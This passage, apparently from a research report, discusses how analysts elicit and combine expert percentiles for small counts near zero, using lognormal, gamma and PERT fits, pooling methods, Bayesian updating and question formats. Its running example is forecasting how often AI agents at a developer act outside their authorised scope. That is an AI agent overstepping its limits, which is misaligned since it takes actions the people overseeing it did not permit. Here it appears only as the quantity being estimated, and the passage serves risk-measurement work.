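None of these experiments asked people for a count that was likely to be close to zero. Soll and Klayman's balloon question and Hansson and colleagues' questions about country populations concern facts that someone could look up. Nobody would give zero as a low estimate of Burma's population, so such questions cannot show how people answer when zero is plausible. The rounding studies included answers of zero, but only as percentages. The experiments show that people tend to make intervals too narrow and often round their answers, but the claim that the same people give unjustified zeros for small counts is an extrapolation.

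Knowledge questions also differ from experts' usual work. *Supplementary material 2*, a plan for elicitation experiments in health care, points out that people can work out a fact from other facts they know, whereas clinicians mostly learn from observing patients. Those observations are uncertain and may be biased. Researchers also can't tell from the correct answer how uncertain a particular person should have been, so they have to judge calibration over many questions.

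The plan's alternative is to control what people learn. Students play practitioners who treat between 6 and 13 patients a day and see how many recover. They then estimate the proportion of all patients who would recover. The researchers know everything the students have observed, so they can calculate the distribution the students should hold and compare it with the students' answers. A similar game could show people a series of days on which an AI agent rarely or never oversteps, then ask for low percentiles of both the count and the expected count. This would show directly whether people answer zero too often.

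### Zeros that experts mean

Analysts have good reason to take many zeros at face value. Zero is the correct 5th percentile for Poisson counts with a known rate of up to 3, and for some larger counts when events share a cause. For example, an expert who expects 2.5 faulty permission settings a year, each leading to four unauthorised acts, should give 0, 8 and 20 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of acts. An analyst who took her median to mean a Poisson distribution with an expected count of 8 would wrongly conclude that her lowest answer should be 4.

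People also give extreme answers because they already know something about what will happen. *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use* reports a survey that asked people to state, using a slider, how likely they were to visit various health services in the next 12 months. Answers bunched at 0%, 50% and 100%. About 24% of respondents were certain that they would visit a dentist, and 6% that they would go to hospital. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because people know about planned hospital admissions in advance and often see some practitioners on a regular schedule. An AI developer's employee may likewise answer zero when asked how many incidents an agent will cause, because they know that the company is about to withdraw it.

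Accurate zeros are still weak evidence of careful thought. If most questions in a survey concern counts with an expected value below 3, an expert who always gives the lowest possible value will be right most of the time. The analyst can detect this habit only by asking about more frequent incidents, or by asking what would have to happen for a year to pass without any. An expert who answered 0, 10 and 15 because the developer might withdraw its agents can name that event and estimate its probability, and her zero is correct if that estimate is 5% or more.

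## What does a zero do to the estimate computed from the answers?

An unjustified zero can make the final estimate too low or too high. The direction of the error depends on how the analyst turns percentiles into a distribution, how they combine several experts' answers, and whether they later revise the result using new evidence.

### Replacing zero with a small number

Analysts often describe an uncertain rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. Zero has no logarithm, so every percentile of the distribution is positive. An analyst who receives a 5th percentile of zero has to replace it with a small positive number before fitting the distribution, and can't tell from the expert's answer how small that number should be.

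Suppose an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles for the expected count are 0.4 and 10, but she rounds the 0.4 to 0. The table shows the lognormal distribution that matches her unrounded answers, then the distributions that result from replacing the 0 with each of three possible values.

| Lowest value used | Median | Mean | 99th percentile | Chance of no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (unrounded) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 19 | 21% |
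| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 26 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 2.9 | 42 | 60% |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 67 | 72% |

As the substitute shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the median falls but the mean rises. A normal curve is symmetric, so on the logarithmic scale the median lies halfway between the 5th percentile a and the 95th percentile b:

median = √(ab)

Dividing a by 100 therefore divides the median by 10. The mean also depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

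σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal curve. A smaller substitute for zero stretches the curve in both directions. The 95th percentile stays at 10, so the upward stretch affects only the top 5% of the distribution, where it produces some extremely high rates. With a substitute of 0.001, rates above 10 account for 88% of the mean, although the expert gave them only a 5% chance.

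For a 95th percentile of 10, substituting about 0.045 for the zero gives the lowest mean, about 2.6. Smaller substitutes give higher means, and below about 0.0002 the mean exceeds the 95th percentile. The expert's unrounded answers imply a mean of 3.2. Substitutes of 0.1 and 0.01 make the mean too low, while 0.001 makes it too high. All three make the chance of at least one incident too low. That chance should be 79%, but it is 28% with a substitute of 0.001.

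A gamma distribution cannot have a percentile of zero either, but it has a much thinner upper tail. Fitted to the same pairs of percentiles, it has a mean of 3.8 for the unrounded answers and 3.1, 2.6 and 2.3 for the three substitutes. Substituting 0.001 for zero therefore leads to an overestimate with one family of curves and an underestimate with the other.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and its companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, avoid runaway tails by fitting a curve with a highest possible value. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and whose mean is

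(a + 4m + b) / 6

The expert's best guess serves as m, and a computer searches for the a and b that best match the interval she stated. The method requires 0 < a ≤ m ≤ b, so the curve can come very close to a low answer of exactly zero but cannot reproduce it. The size of the remaining gap makes little difference to the mean. If m and b stay the same, lowering a from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the mean by less than 0.02. A best guess of zero is a bigger problem, because m must also be positive and has four times the weight of a in the mean.

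### When the lowest value is also the best estimate

Experts on rare events may give the same number as their lowest value and their best estimate. O'Leary, Low-Choy and colleagues (2015) met this problem in *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* when estimating how many species live on the world's coral reefs. Databases list the named species, but taxonomists have to estimate how many more scientists have found but not named, and how many remain undiscovered. A taxonomist might give the database count as both the lowest value and the best estimate.

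In the interviews, each taxonomist first gave an absolute minimum and maximum, then a more realistic lower and upper value and how sure they were that the truth lay between those two values, and finally a best estimate. O'Leary and colleagues chose this order because experts who start with a best estimate may treat the bounds as a margin of error around it rather than as limits that cover all plausible values. The taxonomists could answer in counts, in percentages of the named species or in multiples such as "twice as many".

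The paper's example is the crustacean class Malacostraca, for which five interviews covered three subgroups. About 63% of the estimates were roughly symmetric, 27% had a longer upper side and 7% had a longer lower side. In 20% of cases the best estimate equalled the lower value. One estimate was zero. The first three percentages fit a total of 30 estimates with one left over, which is probably that zero.

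O'Leary and colleagues fitted each curve by least squares. They chose the two parameters that minimized the average squared difference between the expert's three answers and the curve's most likely value and two outer percentiles. For skewed counts they compared logarithms, so that an error from 10 to 20 matters as much as one from 100 to 200. Zero has no logarithm, so the lower answer cannot be zero. Replacing a zero with a tiny number would strongly influence the fit, because on a logarithmic scale 0.001 is as far from 0.1 as 0.1 is from 10.

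They compared four families of curves: the normal, the lognormal, the mirror lognormal (a lognormal flipped so that its long tail points downwards) and the scaled beta (a flexible curve between two bounds). One taxonomist gave a lower value of 300, a best estimate of 300 and an upper value of 450. The scaled beta reproduced these almost exactly, while the lognormal gave 273, 335 and 441. For answers of 240, 343 and 375, the mirror lognormal gave lower and upper values of 230 and 371, and its best estimate was too high. The normal curve did nearly as well as the scaled beta only when the answers were close to symmetric.

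These errors carried over into the total for Malacostraca, which O’Leary and colleagues computed by drawing 100,000 random values from each fitted curve and adding them up. With the scaled beta, the most likely total was 18,877 species and the 95% interval ran from 11,564 to 39,384. With the other families of curves together, the most likely total was 19,925 and the interval ran from 12,882 to 35,134. Their poorer fit raised the most likely total by about 6% and made the interval a fifth narrower.

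A simulation with made-up answers gave similar results. It kept the lower and upper values at 100 and 200 and moved the best estimate from 100 to 200. The scaled beta reproduced the answers throughout. The normal curve did so only when the best estimate was near 150, the lognormal only near 130, and the mirror lognormal only near 180.

The scaled beta had an advantage in these comparisons because it also uses the expert's absolute minimum and maximum to set its bounds. The comparisons measure only how faithfully a curve reproduces the expert's answers. They cannot show which total is closer to the true number of species, because nobody knows that number.

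The simulation also did not include a lower value of zero, and the scaling formula works poorly in that case. It sets the curve's lower bound below the expert's lower value by half the distance between her absolute minimum and her best estimate. If her minimum and lower value are both 0 and her best estimate is 2, the curve starts at −1. An expert who is 90% sure of her range would then appear to give negative counts a chance of about 5%, the absurd result that Hanea and Nane warned of. If her best estimate is also zero, her lower value equals the bound, and the least-squares calculation breaks down.

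The choice of curve may matter less when there are many experts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually cannot match all three answers, and some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would occur within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to curves that matched all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. Changing how he combined the respondents' forecasts made a much larger difference.

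### Combining several experts

Suppose five respondents give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of incidents next year. The table lists their answers and three ways of combining them.

| | 5th | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Respondent 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Respondent 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Respondent 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Respondent 5 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Average | 0.2 | 2.2 | 12.8 |
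| Median | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |

The geometric mean of the five answers is the fifth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. Respondent 4's zero does this to the middle percentile. Her answer may still be correct, because her middle percentile is zero if she sees at least a 50% chance of a year without incidents. If the analyst replaces her zero with 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, the geometric mean becomes 1.2, 0.79 or 0.50. Leaving her out gives 2.3.

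Ordinary averages are more sensitive to high answers. Respondent 5's answer of 40 makes up more than 60% of the sum behind the average of 12.8, and without it the average would be 6. In the survey that Adamczewski reanalysed, some researchers estimated the number of years until there was a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 40 years, and the average was about 508,000 years.

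With medians, respondent 5 could have answered 400 without changing the result. But medians also don't show how many people answered zero. The combined 5th percentile is zero because more than half the respondents answered zero, and it would still be zero if one of those four had given a higher number. If experts commonly answer zero out of habit, the median will be zero too, while the average of 0.2 at least reflects respondent 3's nonzero answer.

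An average of 0.2 is nevertheless misleading as the 5th percentile of a count. Respondents 1, 2 and 5 each imply at least a 5% chance of no incidents, and respondent 4 implies at least 50%. Even if respondent 3 sees no such chance, the average probability is at least

(5% + 5% + 0% + 50% + 5%) / 5 = 13%

A distribution with this much probability at zero has 5th and 10th percentiles of zero. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of one false zero. If respondent 5 wrote zero out of habit and actually sees almost no chance of a year without incidents, the minimum falls only to 12%.

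The upper ends can differ too. Suppose respondent 5 gives a 35% chance of more than 8 incidents, and the other four give a 3% chance on average. The average probability is then 9.4%, nearly twice the 5% it would be if the combined median of 8 were really the 95th percentile.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that averaging percentiles treats the experts' answers as imperfect estimates of one underlying distribution, so high and low answers should cancel. Averaging probabilities instead treats each expert as describing a possible future, and keeps their disagreement as part of the uncertainty. The two methods always produce the same mean, but averaging percentiles never gives a larger variance. In one of their examples, two forecasts of disease cases follow normal curves with means of 100 and 120 and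 standard deviations of 10 and 5, respectively. Averaging percentiles gives a normal curve with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5, while averaging probabilities gives a curve with two humps and a standard deviation of about 12.7.

The difference is clearer if one expert's 90% interval for the number of incidents is 0 to 4 and another's is 20 to 24. Averaging their percentiles gives 10 to 14, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the variance of the averaged percentiles does not depend on how far apart the experts' answers are, so moving the two intervals further apart would not widen the combined one.

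Cooke also tested the methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered some questions whose answers the researchers knew. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged percentiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, and the averaged probabilities in only 2. However, *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that averaged percentiles performed better for forecasts of economic growth and inflation, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

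One possible reason for the conflict is that economic forecasters work from much the same published data, so more of their disagreement may be noise. Experts on AI incidents more likely disagree because they have different failures in mind, which favours averaging probabilities. But if every expert is well calibrated and they disagree, the average of their probabilities is too spread out. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) therefore proposes a compromise between the two methods. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* instead recommends medians, which it found better calibrated than averaged probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Under certain conditions, medians of percentiles and medians of probabilities give the same result.

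*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* in effect averages probabilities, because each run of its simulation picks one expert at random and uses that person's estimates throughout. In the ransomware scenario that the human experts assessed, the mean total risk was above the 75th percentile of the simulated results. A median would have given a much lower figure from the same answers.

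Analysts who only need the chance of at least one incident can combine the experts' probabilities for that event. The ordinary average barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. In Adamczewski's example, two experts answer 1% and 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first expert had answered 0.1%, the average would still be about 5%. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Converted back to a probability, the result is 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this method, also known as logarithmic pooling, gives serious weight to experts' low probabilities. This is an advantage only if the experts actually believe the probabilities are that low.

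An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so it makes the geometric mean of the odds zero whatever the other answers are, unless one of them is 100%, which makes the mean undefined. In the AI survey, the median probability that machines could do every occupation within ten years was 0%, while the average was 6%. Adamczewski could have raised very low probabilities to a minimum, such as 1% or 0.1%, and lowered very high ones to match. He decided against this for his main result because the choice of limit is subjective and "massively affects the results". When a lognormal is fitted with a positive number in place of zero, the choice of that number is also subjective and strongly affects the result.

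### Updating after a year without incidents

The shape of the fitted curve near zero also determines how quickly an analyst lowers the estimate when no incidents occur. Experts A and B both expected 2 incidents a year and gave zero as the 5th percentile of the count, but A's gamma distribution had a shape of 4 and a scale of 0.5, while B's had a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 4.

If a year then passes without incidents, Bayes' rule tells the analyst to multiply the density at each rate λ by exp(−λ). As before, the result is a gamma distribution with the same shape k but a scale of s/(1+s) instead of s, so

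new expected count = ks / (1 + s)

After a year with a count of zero, expert A's expected yearly count is 4 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 1.33, and expert B's is 0.5 × 4 / 5 = 0.40. The probability of another zero the next year rises from 20% to 32% for expert A and from 45% to 75% for expert B.

Expert B would also react more strongly to a bad year. If four incidents had occurred that year, the shape of each distribution would have increased by 4, and the new expected counts would be 2.67 for expert A and 3.60 for expert B. Expert B's beliefs contain less information, so one year of data changes them more. If an expert holds A's beliefs but her zero misleads an analyst into giving her B's distribution, the analyst will understate the expected count by a factor of more than three after a quiet year.

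The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every incident. If monitoring has a one-in-four chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, the analyst should multiply by exp(−λ/4) instead. A year without detected incidents then lowers the expected counts only to 1.78 and 1.00.

Updating has an even larger effect on the lognormal fits. The table shows the expected count for the expert who rounded 0.4 to 0, before and after a year with no incidents.

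| Lowest value used | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (unrounded) | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.15 |

The substitute 0.001, which gave the highest expected count before the quiet year, gives the lowest one after it. Most of the 5.0 came from rates above 10, at which a year without incidents has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. The quiet year therefore practically rules out those rates and leaves a curve concentrated near zero. An analyst who used 0.001 would have overestimated the expected count by more than half at the start of the year and underestimated it by a factor of more than six at the end. Even if we know that an expert's zero is false, we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low without knowing what the analyst did with the zero.

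## Which questions keep the lower end informative?

Experts with very different beliefs can all honestly give zero as the 5th percentile of a small count, but their answers to other questions can differ. The table shows how the three earlier experts, who each expect an average of 2 unauthorised acts in the coming year, would answer if they reported their beliefs exactly. The first is certain of that rate, expert A is moderately unsure of it and expert B is very unsure.

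| Quantity | Certain of 2 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of the year's count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of no act | 14% | 20% | 45% |
| Median and 95th percentile, given at least one act | 2 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 11 |
| Chance of ten or more acts | 0.005% | 0.16% | 3.7% |
| 95th percentile of the time until the first act | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 100 years |
| Chance that the expected count is below 0.1 | 0% | 0.006% | 18% |
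| 5th percentile of the total for ten identical developers | 13 | 6 | 0 |

### Letting the expert state her confidence

The smallest change is to use the four-question format described earlier, in which the expert states her own confidence: "Realistically, what is the lowest number of times an AI agent at this developer will act outside its authorised scope in the coming year? What is the highest? What is your best guess? How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the number will lie between your lowest and highest?"

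*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared this format with one in which the analyst sets the confidence level. In two studies, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious diseases, and in a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals from the four questions contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies involved other people and other questions. The second and third studies provide better evidence because they compared the two formats directly. Overconfidence was 0.61 standard deviations lower with the four questions, with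 a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing.

The format does little to keep the lower end of a small count informative. The expert can still answer zero, and the analyst can't tell from her stated confidence how much of the remaining probability lies below the interval and how much lies above it. The analyst can even create a zero that the expert never gave. Suppose she gives a low of 1, a high of 8 and a best estimate of 4 with 60% confidence, but the analyst needs a 90% interval. One simple method is to multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives an interval from −0.5 to 10. The analyst then has to cut the interval off at zero, which replaces the expert's low of 1 with 0.

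### Asking for the chance of no incident first

A two-part question separates the probability of zero from the rest of the distribution. The analyst first asks, "What is the chance that no AI agent at this developer will act outside its authorised scope in the coming year?" The analyst then asks, "Suppose that at least one does. What number of such acts has a 50% chance of not being exceeded? What number has a 95% chance?"

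To combine the answers, let G(y) be the chance of at most y acts given that there is at least one. For any y of 1 or more, the overall chance of at most y acts is the chance of none plus the chance of at least one multiplied by G(y):

F(y) = P(0) + (1 − P(0)) G(y)

Setting F(y) ≥ u and solving for G(y) gives the overall percentile for any probability u greater than P(0). It is the smallest y for which

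G(y) ≥ (u − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

With P(0) = 0.45 and u = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.50/0.55, or 0.91, so the overall 95th percentile is the 91st percentile given at least one act. The overall median is the 9th percentile given at least one act, and the overall 5th percentile is zero.

Expert B gives 11 as her 95th percentile if there is at least one act, but her overall 95th percentile is only 8. An analyst who mistook 11 for the overall figure would set it too high, at roughly the 97th percentile of her overall distribution.

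There is little point in asking for the 5th percentile in the second part. Given at least one act, expert A sees a 33% chance of exactly one and expert B a 32% chance, so both would have to answer 1, which has replaced 0 as the lowest possible count. An answer of 0 would show the analyst that the expert had overlooked the word "suppose".

The first part offers only two categories, which may pull small probabilities towards 50%. It also doesn't distinguish an expert who is as unsure of the rate as expert B from one who is certain that the rate is 0.8, because both give a 45% chance of no act. If exposure increased tenfold, the chance of no act would be 16% for expert B and 0.03% for the expert who is certain of 0.8.

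### Fixed thresholds and bins

The expert can give probabilities for numbers of acts that the analyst has chosen, instead of naming the numbers. The analyst could ask, "How likely is it that AI agents at this developer will act outside their authorised scope at least once in the coming year?" and then repeat the question for at least 3, 10 and 30 times. Expert A would answer 80%, 32%, 0.16% and practically zero. Expert B would answer 55%, 27%, 3.7% and 0.03%.

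The first answer gives the chance of no act, and the others give points on the upper part of the distribution. The analyst has to interpolate between thresholds to find a percentile. The analyst can also check the answers for consistency, since the chance of at least 10 acts cannot exceed the chance of at least 3. The main difficulty is rounding, because expert A may round 0.16% to 0%, and expert B may do the same with 0.03%, unless the analyst invites answers such as "1 in 600".

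The same thresholds can also define bins. The analyst says, "Here are 100 chips, each worth a 1% chance. Divide them among none, 1 or 2, 3 to 9, 10 to 29, and 30 or more acts." Expert B would place about 45, 28, 23, 4 and 0 chips. Unlike answers to separate threshold questions, the chips always add up to 100%.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested a version of this format in which people typed a probability for every bin. In the first experiment, 103 residents of Pittsburgh predicted the city's high temperature one month ahead in three ways. The 90% intervals they gave contained the true temperature 74% of the time, as did the intervals between their 5th and 95th percentiles. The 90% intervals that the researchers computed from the bins contained it 88% of the time. These were no wider on average than the percentile intervals (32°F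 against 33°F), but their widths varied much less.

In the third experiment, 334 people estimated when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected. Both formats allowed only years within the century, so the answers had firm bounds, as counts do at zero. The intervals from the bins contained the correct year 77% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary 90% intervals, and were twice as wide. People who had used the bins first also gave wider ordinary intervals, averaging 21 years compared with 16 for those who had not. Haran and colleagues take this as a sign that the bins had made people consider more possibilities. Hu and Simmons (2023) see a similar logic in asking for the two ends of an interval separately, which makes people consult their knowledge twice.

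However, the choice of bins affected the answers. In the second experiment, 116 people predicted the temperature in Washington, DC. Some gave ordinary 90% intervals, which contained the actual temperature only 29% of the time. The others assigned probabilities to either ten or twenty bins covering a range of 100°F or 200°F, plus an open-ended bin at each end, and the resulting intervals contained it 74% of the time. People with twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people with ten. The additional bins did not make up for their smaller size, so the intervals were narrower. Doubling the range without changing the bin size did not affect the intervals' width.

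The same effect could do more harm with small counts. Suppose expert B spreads a fifth of her probability evenly over the five bins, whatever she believes. The probability she gives to 30 or more acts rises from 0.03% to 4%, and her 95th percentile moves from 8 to somewhere between 10 and 29. The probability she gives to no acts falls only from 45% to 40%. Moving probability towards extreme values may help overconfident people, which could explain part of the improvement that Haran and colleagues found. An analyst can measure the effect by giving half the experts different bins.

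The analyst must also take care when turning bins into an interval. Haran and colleagues started from the most probable bin and added its neighbours until they reached 90%. For expert B, the most probable bin is "none", so this method would give an interval from 0 to 6, her 90th percentile. The analyst can avoid this problem by adding up the chips from the bottom, but would need narrower bins to locate the 95th percentile exactly.

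A count has no natural maximum from which to build the bins. For such quantities, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) recommends asking the expert for an upper limit first, or asking for percentiles instead. But an overconfident expert may set the limit too low and exclude the worst years. An open-ended top bin avoids this, although the analyst then has to decide how far it extends.

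### Chips compared with repeated halving

The planned game described earlier, in which students treat simulated patients, has since been used to compare chips directly with a method called bisection. In bisection, the expert names a midpoint that the true value is equally likely to lie above or below, then divides each half the same way. *Supplementary material 3* gives the results for 72 students, who each made two estimates with each method.

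After 25 days of treating patients with a constant chance of recovery, the students gave distributions that were far too wide, with standard deviations 4.7 times the correct value using bisection and 3.7 times using chips. After 10 days on which the chance of recovery varied, their distributions were too narrow, at 0.59 and 0.52 times the correct value. Chips gave narrower distributions in both situations, so their standard deviations were closer to correct than bisection's only when the chance of recovery was constant. The widths differed much more between the two situations than between the two methods.

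In the patient game, average estimates of the recovery rate were within 2 percentage points of the correct value whether students used chips or bisection. Of the 72 students, 47 said they would prefer to use chips in future, and 23 preferred bisection. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) also controlled what people saw, but they found that accuracy depended strongly on the method.

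The true average recovery rates in this comparison lay between 30% and 70%, so no student had to judge a quantity near zero. Bisection would work badly near zero. Expert B's median count is 1, but she sees a 45% chance of a lower count and a 37% chance of a higher one, so no number divides her distribution evenly. If the analyst then asks her to halve the part below 1, the only possible count is zero.

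With too few chips, an expert cannot express small probabilities accurately. The students received twice as many chips as bins, following the rule in *Supplementary material 2*. With five bins, expert B would have ten chips worth 10% each, so she would have to round her 3.7% for "10 to 29" to either 0% or 10%. One hundred chips would be better for rare events.

*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerised alternative in which people make a series of choices instead of naming values. The computer keeps the range that their choices have not ruled out. In four experiments, this method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight processes in which people estimated values directly. But an expert who never rules out zero would still get a range that starts at zero.

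### Time until the first incident

An expert can express a very low rate as a very long wait, so the analyst asks, "Starting on 1 January, how long will it be until an AI agent at this developer first acts outside its authorised scope? Give the times by which you think there is a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that this will have happened."

With a gamma distribution for the rate, the chance that no act has occurred by time t, in years, is

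(1 + st)⁻ᵏ

At the 95th percentile this chance is 5%. For expert B, with k = 0.5 and s = 4, 1 + 4t must equal 400, so t is almost 100 years. Expert A's 95th percentile is 2.2 years. The 95th percentile of the time thus shows the experts' uncertainty about low rates, which is hidden when the 5th percentile of the count is zero. The 5th percentile of the time is of little use, since it is between 9 and 10 days for all three experts in the table.

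The drawback is that expert B has to imagine the agents and safeguards staying the same for a century. If she can answer "more than a year" instead, the analyst learns only how likely she thinks it is that no act will occur in the year, which they could have asked directly. The analyst also can't infer from the time until the first act how many will follow.

Analysts should avoid asking for the average wait. Expert A expects 2 acts a year, which suggests a wait of 6 months, but her average wait is 8 months because low rates make some waits very long. Expert B's average wait is infinite.

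### The expected count in powers of ten

If the analyst needs the rate itself, they can ask about it on a scale wide enough to cover very low values: "Imagine many years like the coming one, with the same agents, safeguards and amount of use. How likely is each of these average rates for such acts: less than once a century, between once a century and once a decade, between once a decade and once a year, between 1 and 10 times a year, and more than 10 times a year?"

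Expert B would give the five ranges 6%, 12%, 34%, 45% and 3%. Expert A would give 14% to the third range, 86% to the fourth and almost nothing to the others. This question separates their beliefs about low rates more directly than any other single question in the table, and the analyst can adjust the answers to any exposure if the rate per hour stays the same.

These answers are useful only if the expert thinks about the average. If expert B thinks about next year's count instead, she may assign her whole 45% chance of no act to "less than once a century", which should get only 6%. Asking separately for the chance of no act would help expose this mistake, because the two answers would be suspiciously alike.

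Spreading probability evenly across the ranges is also riskier on this scale. If expert A spreads a fifth of her probability evenly over the five ranges, the two lowest each receive 4%. Her 5th percentile for the expected count then falls from 0.68 to somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, only because the analyst offered those ranges. The lowest range also combines very rare events with impossible ones, so an analyst who cares about the difference has to ask separately how likely it is that the event is impossible.

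### Ten developers instead of one

Asking about a larger exposure, such as ten developers instead of one, can lift the lowest percentile above zero without requiring the expert to estimate an abstract rate. The analyst says, "Imagine ten developers identical to this one, with the same agents, safeguards and amount of use. The underlying rate of unauthorised acts is unknown, but it is the same for all ten. How many such acts will occur in total across the ten in the coming year?" The expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the total.

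This has the same effect as a tenfold increase in use, which lowers the chance of no act to 0.0008 for expert A but only to 0.16 for expert B. Expert A's 5th percentile is then 6, or 0.6 per developer, which is close to the 5th percentile of 0.68 for her expected count. Expert B's 5th percentile is still zero. Lowering her chance of no act to 5% would take 100 identical developers, which few people could picture. The method therefore works only when uncertainty about the rate is moderate.

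If the answer is still zero, the analyst can ask for the chance that all ten developers go through the year without an act. This chance and the chance that a single developer does so together determine both parameters of a gamma distribution. Expert B's answers of 45% for one developer and 16% for all ten recover a shape of about 0.5 and a scale of about 4. For expert A, the fit is sensitive to small changes in her answer. If she says 1% instead of 0.08% for all ten developers, the fitted mean rises from 2 to 2.9 and the shape falls from 4 to 1.6.

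The analyst can tell the two experts apart only if expert B assumes that all ten developers share one rate. If she instead imagines ten developers, each with its own unknown rate, low rates at some will tend to offset high rates at others. The chance of no act at all ten would be 0.45 to the tenth power, or about 0.03%, and her 5th percentile would be 6, the same answer expert A gives when she has understood the question. To check which assumption an expert is making, the analyst can ask, "If you learned that five of the developers had no acts, would you expect fewer at the other five?" An expert who has a shared but uncertain rate in mind should say yes.

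Asking about ten copies of the developer increases the exposure without changing the technology. Asking about the same developer over ten years also increases the exposure, but AI agents and their safeguards change too quickly for the answer to show what an expert expects in the coming year. Suppose two experts both expect 2 acts in the coming year, but one thinks the number will double every year and the other thinks it will halve. Over ten years they expect 2,046 and 4 acts, so dividing by ten gives about 205 and 0.4 a year, although both expect 2 in the coming year. The ten-year total also depends on agents that nobody has built yet.

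### Showing experts what their answers imply

Experts may not notice what their answers imply until the analyst tells them. In the patient game, the computer showed a summary that began "Your answers imply" and let the students revise their estimates. An analyst could say to an expert who has answered 0, 10 and 15, "Your lowest answer implies at least a 1 in 20 chance that no agent will overstep all year. Your highest implies at most a 1 in 20 chance of more than 15 acts. Do you agree with both?" If the analyst mentioned only the zero, the expert might take that as a hint that it is wrong.

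This kind of feedback needs no fitted curve, but further checks do. For instance, the analyst should ask expert B whether she believes there is a 5% chance of less than one act in 127 years, or whether that figure comes only from the curve. Software such as MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* can fit distributions to an expert's chips and display percentiles. Its distributions, which include the normal, gamma and lognormal, are all continuous. An analyst using it for an expected count still has to calculate the chance of no act. The gamma formula (1+s)⁻ᵏ is enough for this.

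The students received such feedback with both methods, so the comparison cannot show whether it made them more accurate. A later experiment in the series tested how people respond to other people's answers by showing 72 students an invented group estimate and letting them change their own. Of the 35 who used chips, 20 changed their estimates, compared with 12 of the 37 who used bisection. When the group disagreed with them and was more certain, 14 of 23 revised their answers, and the standard deviations of their distributions shrank by 19% on average.

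Confident colleagues could therefore persuade an expert to narrow her range, and if they all answered zero, she may drop a correct answer above zero. It is safer to show her what her own answers imply and record her revised answers before she sees anyone else's.

### A short sequence of questions

For most purposes, an analyst can combine three of these formats and finish with feedback. They should begin by fixing the definition of an act and the number of agent-hours, and then ask:

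1. "What is the chance that no AI agent at this developer will act outside its authorised scope in the coming year? You may give a fraction of a percent."
2. "Suppose that at least one does. What number of acts would you then have a 50% chance of not exceeding? And a 95% chance?"
3. "Imagine ten identical developers that share the same unknown rate. What are your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for their total?" If the 5th percentile is zero, the analyst adds, "What is the chance that none of the ten has any such act?"
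4. "Here is what your answers imply. Would you like to change any of them?"

The question in powers of ten is a useful addition for experts used to thinking in rates. O'Leary and colleagues deliberately asked for the limits before the best estimate, and an analyst who also wants a single best guess can do the same by asking for it last.

None of these trials tested any part of this sequence on counts known to be close to zero. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues came closest, with disease rates and animal populations, but their results support letting experts choose their own confidence level, which is not part of the sequence. Haran and colleagues' experiments give some reason to ask for probabilities instead of the ends of an interval, though only for temperatures and election years. The arithmetic that links the answers is sound, but nobody in these trials had to imagine ten developers with one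 shared, unknown rate. That is probably the hardest step, so an analyst should test it with a few experts before relying on it.

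## Can answers already collected be corrected?

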